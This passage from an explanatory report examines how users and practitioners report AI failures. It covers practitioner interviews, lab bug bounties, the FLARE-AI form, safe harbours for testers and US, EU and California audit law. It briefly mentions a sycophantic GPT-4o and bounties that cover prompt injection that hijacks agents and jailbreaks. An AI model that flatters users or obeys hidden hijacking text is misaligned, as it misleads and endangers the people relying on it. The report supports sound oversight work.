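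For a 2022 study, Deng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners who had seen many of these problems in their own work. All of them already used fairness software or tests run by their own teams. The software gave overall scores but could not show why an output had offended someone, and teams sometimes needed users to tell them what a fair result would be. One team was building a model to predict who would donate to an institution. After talking to donors from minority backgrounds, the team realised that its data favoured privileged groups and changed how it defined the problem.

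Finding the right people was difficult, and six practitioners relied heavily on personal networks or existing customers. One American company with few Asian employees needed users from Japan and Korea to judge whether its labels for the sea between the two countries might offend people, but it struggled to recruit them.

This helps explain why teams turned to crowdwork platforms, such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk or their companies' own versions. These platforms reach many people quickly, and paying them is simple because each worker completes a fixed task. One team asked crowdworkers to flag offensive sentences and found many that its language models had missed. But crowdwork is usually organized more around the task than around who the workers are, and a fee per task suits a fixed question better than an open investigation. One practitioner wondered whether to pay people for their time,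 for chatting or for generating hypotheses.

Crowdwork encourages teams to settle disagreements by majority vote, a method that would have discarded some valid reports in the WeAudit study. Several practitioners knew of this risk but had no efficient way to find the important exceptions among thousands of reports.

### What stops them from acting

All 12 practitioners said they needed clear numbers to persuade managers and colleagues. One of them had "a complex story" about users' experiences, but developers wanted to know what percentage of users thought the recommendations were bad. A product manager called the practitioner's contribution "distracting and counterproductive". However, another practitioner said that accounts of users' bad experiences persuaded business owners much better than numbers did. Both accounts are plausible, since a vivid case can get a manager's attention and a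 percentage helps the manager justify spending money on one problem over another.

Demands for large-scale evidence can be circular. One practitioner who wanted to test language products with marginalised communities could not get enough resources because the company's data scientists first wanted large-scale evidence, which did not exist because the company had not counted these communities as users. An operator could avoid this by paying for a small test solely to decide whether a larger one is worthwhile.

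Eight of the 12 practitioners said that companies prioritise some users' reports over others'. One, who called this "yelling power", said the business team would deal with concerns from researchers at a major institute before concerns about the same product from one person at a community college. Another said that business teams sometimes ignored findings from people outside a product's target audience. A community can partly compensate by reporting jointly with a well-known organisation, but companies would still be prioritising reports by influence rather than by the seriousness of the failure.

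Half of the practitioners worried about publicity. One recalled users who had searched for a model's worst outputs and turned them into a story on social media instead of reporting them. Another said a detailed report "would be extremely useful if it only goes to us". A private report gives the operator time to fix the fault but removes much of the pressure to do so.

Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from computer security, under which the tester keeps quiet for an agreed period and may then publish if the operator has not fixed the problem. The right period depends on the harm. The benefits office should get days rather than months, because its chatbot may wrongly turn away more claimants each week. The office could also send questions about earnings to staff until it fixes the fault.

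Three of the practitioners did this work on their own initiative, outside their official roles, so a report could lose its only supporter if one of them left. Everyone in the study worked in the United States, mostly at large companies, and cared about harmful AI behaviour. Operators without such employees probably find it at least as hard to act on reports.

More recent cases suggest these problems persist. In the accessibility interviews published in 2025, teams disagreed over who should pay for repairs. That same year, OpenAI gave favourable metrics more weight than its testers' unease about the sycophantic GPT-4o. Neither case shows how often operators act on reports, and a comparison with 2022 would require knowing what share of reports led to a tested repair.

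### What the main laboratories accept

The comparison by Longpre and colleagues included four channels at three of the largest developers. Coordination here means sharing reports with other organisations or working with them on a response.

| Channel | What it covers | Allows anonymity | Allows public disclosure | Provides for coordination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
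| Google's AI reward programme | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Safety incidents | No | No | No |

OpenAI's content form was the only one meant for safety incidents rather than vulnerabilities, and it offered none of these three features. Someone reporting a harmful answer therefore had fewer options than someone reporting a security weakness.

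OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March for failures that do not count as security vulnerabilities. It covers agents that take harmful actions, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around its account restrictions. OpenAI's safety and security teams assess the submissions and can pass them between the safety and security bounties. Reports of hidden text that hijacks a user's agent qualify only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but a fault that appears one time in ten can still affect many people if millions use the product.

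OpenAI may also reward other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Wrong advice about benefits from a chatbot might qualify, but a speech system's garbling of stuttered speech probably would not, because the developer may have to collect new recordings and retrain the model to fix it. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, though OpenAI runs private contests for some.

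Other bounties have been similarly narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared seven developers. Anthropic was offering up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous questions. Google paid for certain attacks but excluded jailbreaks, Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security, and DeepSeek offered nothing comparable. None of these categories specifically covers poor performance for a language or disability group. People who find such failures can still report them through a rating button or a content form, but they can't expect the attention that a security flaw gets through a bounty.

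### A common form and a shared route

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to make it easier to report any kind of flaw. The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, then shows only the relevant questions. Six fields are required, and people can fill in up to 30 to give more detail. They can download the finished report without sending it to anyone, or choose which organisations should receive it.

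Reporting a failure to several organisations is useful when operators share a model. The benefits office may have bought its chatbot from a supplier that uses another company's language model. If the supplier wrote the faulty question about last month's pay, the supplier can fix it. If the underlying model misunderstands irregular earnings, its developer needs to know, and so do other offices that use it. The claimants can't tell which of these is the cause, so all three organisations should receive the same report and agree who will investigate.

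At present, telling other organisations about a flaw is mostly left to the person who found it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

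When FLARE-AI opened as a demonstration in July, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Its designers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Most of the experts they consulted were from North America and Europe. A central service could also attract attackers looking for unrepaired flaws, so FLARE-AI does not store reports by default. More importantly, a better form helps organisations receive reports and reproduce failures, but it does not oblige anyone to repair the system.

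### Legal protection for testers

Testing a system without permission may be risky. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models can lose access or face legal threats, as Facebook's action against the New York University researchers showed. The usual proposal is a safe harbour, in which an operator promises not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. The rules might forbid looking at other people's data or disrupting the service.

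Operators can reasonably object that a tester and an attacker may send identical prompts. Rules about testers' conduct partly address this, because they let the operator judge what the person did with the result. But an operator's promise not to penalize testers who follow its rules binds only that operator and cannot protect them from criminal law. Because even possessing child sexual abuse material can be illegal, FLARE-AI directs people who find it to the proper authorities instead of accepting the evidence.

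Longpre and colleagues call for protecting "good-faith security researchers", which might not include a delivery driver who pools pay records or a blind person who tests an app. US courts have protected researchers and journalists who break a website's terms of service, and DeVrio and colleagues suggest extending that protection to members of the public who investigate harm. A safe harbour for user-led audits would need to define good faith by how people test rather than by their profession.

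### When the operator does not act

DeVrio and colleagues collected 96 cases in which people without control over an algorithm tried to reduce its harm. The cases contained 169 separate responses. Some protected people directly, such as changing a search term to avoid offensive results. Others pressured the operator or built people's capacity to act later, for instance by sharing information in a group chat. The researchers did not rate how well each response worked, and they could include only responses that left a public trace.

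Publicity is often the quickest way to get a system changed. Twitter reduced its use of automatic cropping after users publicised their tests, and Instacart ended its price tests within two weeks of the findings being published. In 2020, students in Britain and elsewhere protested against exam grades set by an algorithm, and the authorities replaced those grades with teachers' grades. The new grades still differed from what students would have received if nobody had used the algorithm, so withdrawing a system does not necessarily undo its effects. Publicity works whether or not the accusation is right, as in the Apple Card case.

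People can also refuse to use a system as its operator intends. Uber and Lyft drivers turned off their apps at agreed times, which made drivers look scarce and raised fares. This worked because the companies needed many drivers at once. A driver acting alone would only have lost money. Most drivers could not have stayed away for long, because they depended on the income.

Courts and regulators are slower but can obtain records that an operator would not show to users. They are better suited to harms hidden in individual decisions, such as those about credit limits or pay. A worker at the Spanish company Plastic Forte complained to the data protection agency after discovering that the firm was secretly using facial recognition to monitor working hours. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission made Weight Watchers pay a fine and delete children's data and the algorithms it had built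 from that data. Litigation is riskier without good evidence, as the Yelp lawsuits showed.

All these routes take time and effort, often from people the system has already harmed. DeVrio and colleagues, who found that documented responses came largely from marginalised communities, want researchers to help turn complaints into evidence that officials will accept. But they also argue that operators should find and address harms before anyone has to complain.

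### Whether the law gives communities a say

A legal right to take part would give affected people a role in the assessment, while a weaker right to be heard would only require someone to consider their views. Recent rules in the United States and the European Union provide little of either.

| Measure | Right to take part | Right to be heard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US federal memorandum, 2024 | No | No enforceable right, but agencies had to consult |
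| US federal memorandum, 2025 | No | No enforceable right, but agencies seek feedback where appropriate |
| EU fundamental-rights impact assessment | No | No, though the Act encourages consultation |
| California's AB 1405 | No | Only to report an auditor's misconduct |
| California's SB 813 | Not guaranteed, because audits are optional | Not guaranteed, because audits are optional |

In a 2024 memorandum, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to consult affected communities about AI that could affect people's rights. The memorandum's 2025 replacement refers more generally to feedback from end users and the public. Both are instructions to agencies, so a community that an agency fails to consult generally can't use them to demand a hearing in court.

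The EU's AI Act requires certain organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. They must identify the groups affected, assess the risks, and arrange ways to reduce those risks and provide redress. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the Act encourages involving these groups only "where appropriate". The phrase comes from a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no duty by itself. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, and the earliest now apply from 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Ragnedda and Ruiu want the EU to use the extra time to make participation compulsory for public uses with serious consequences.

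California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, while AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. OpenAI supported both bills. BSA, a software trade association, opposed them, though it welcomed late amendments clarifying that SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit. Illinois went further in July by requiring annual independent audits of major developers of advanced AI, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

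According to the legislature's summary of AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must be independent of the company they audit and must give it a report. Any individual can report a registered auditor's misconduct. The summary doesn't mention a role for affected people in the audit or a duty to show them the results. A community could therefore report an auditor's conflict of interest, but would have no stated right to complain that the auditor had ignored the community's language.

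From 2029, AB 1405 will also bar unregistered people from conducting a "covered AI audit", which Xinhua describes as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. That definition probably excludes most user audits, which test a product from outside. Benefits claimants probably wouldn't need to register to check a benefits chatbot's answers, but a community group probably would if it sold assessments of whether companies' internal controls met state law.
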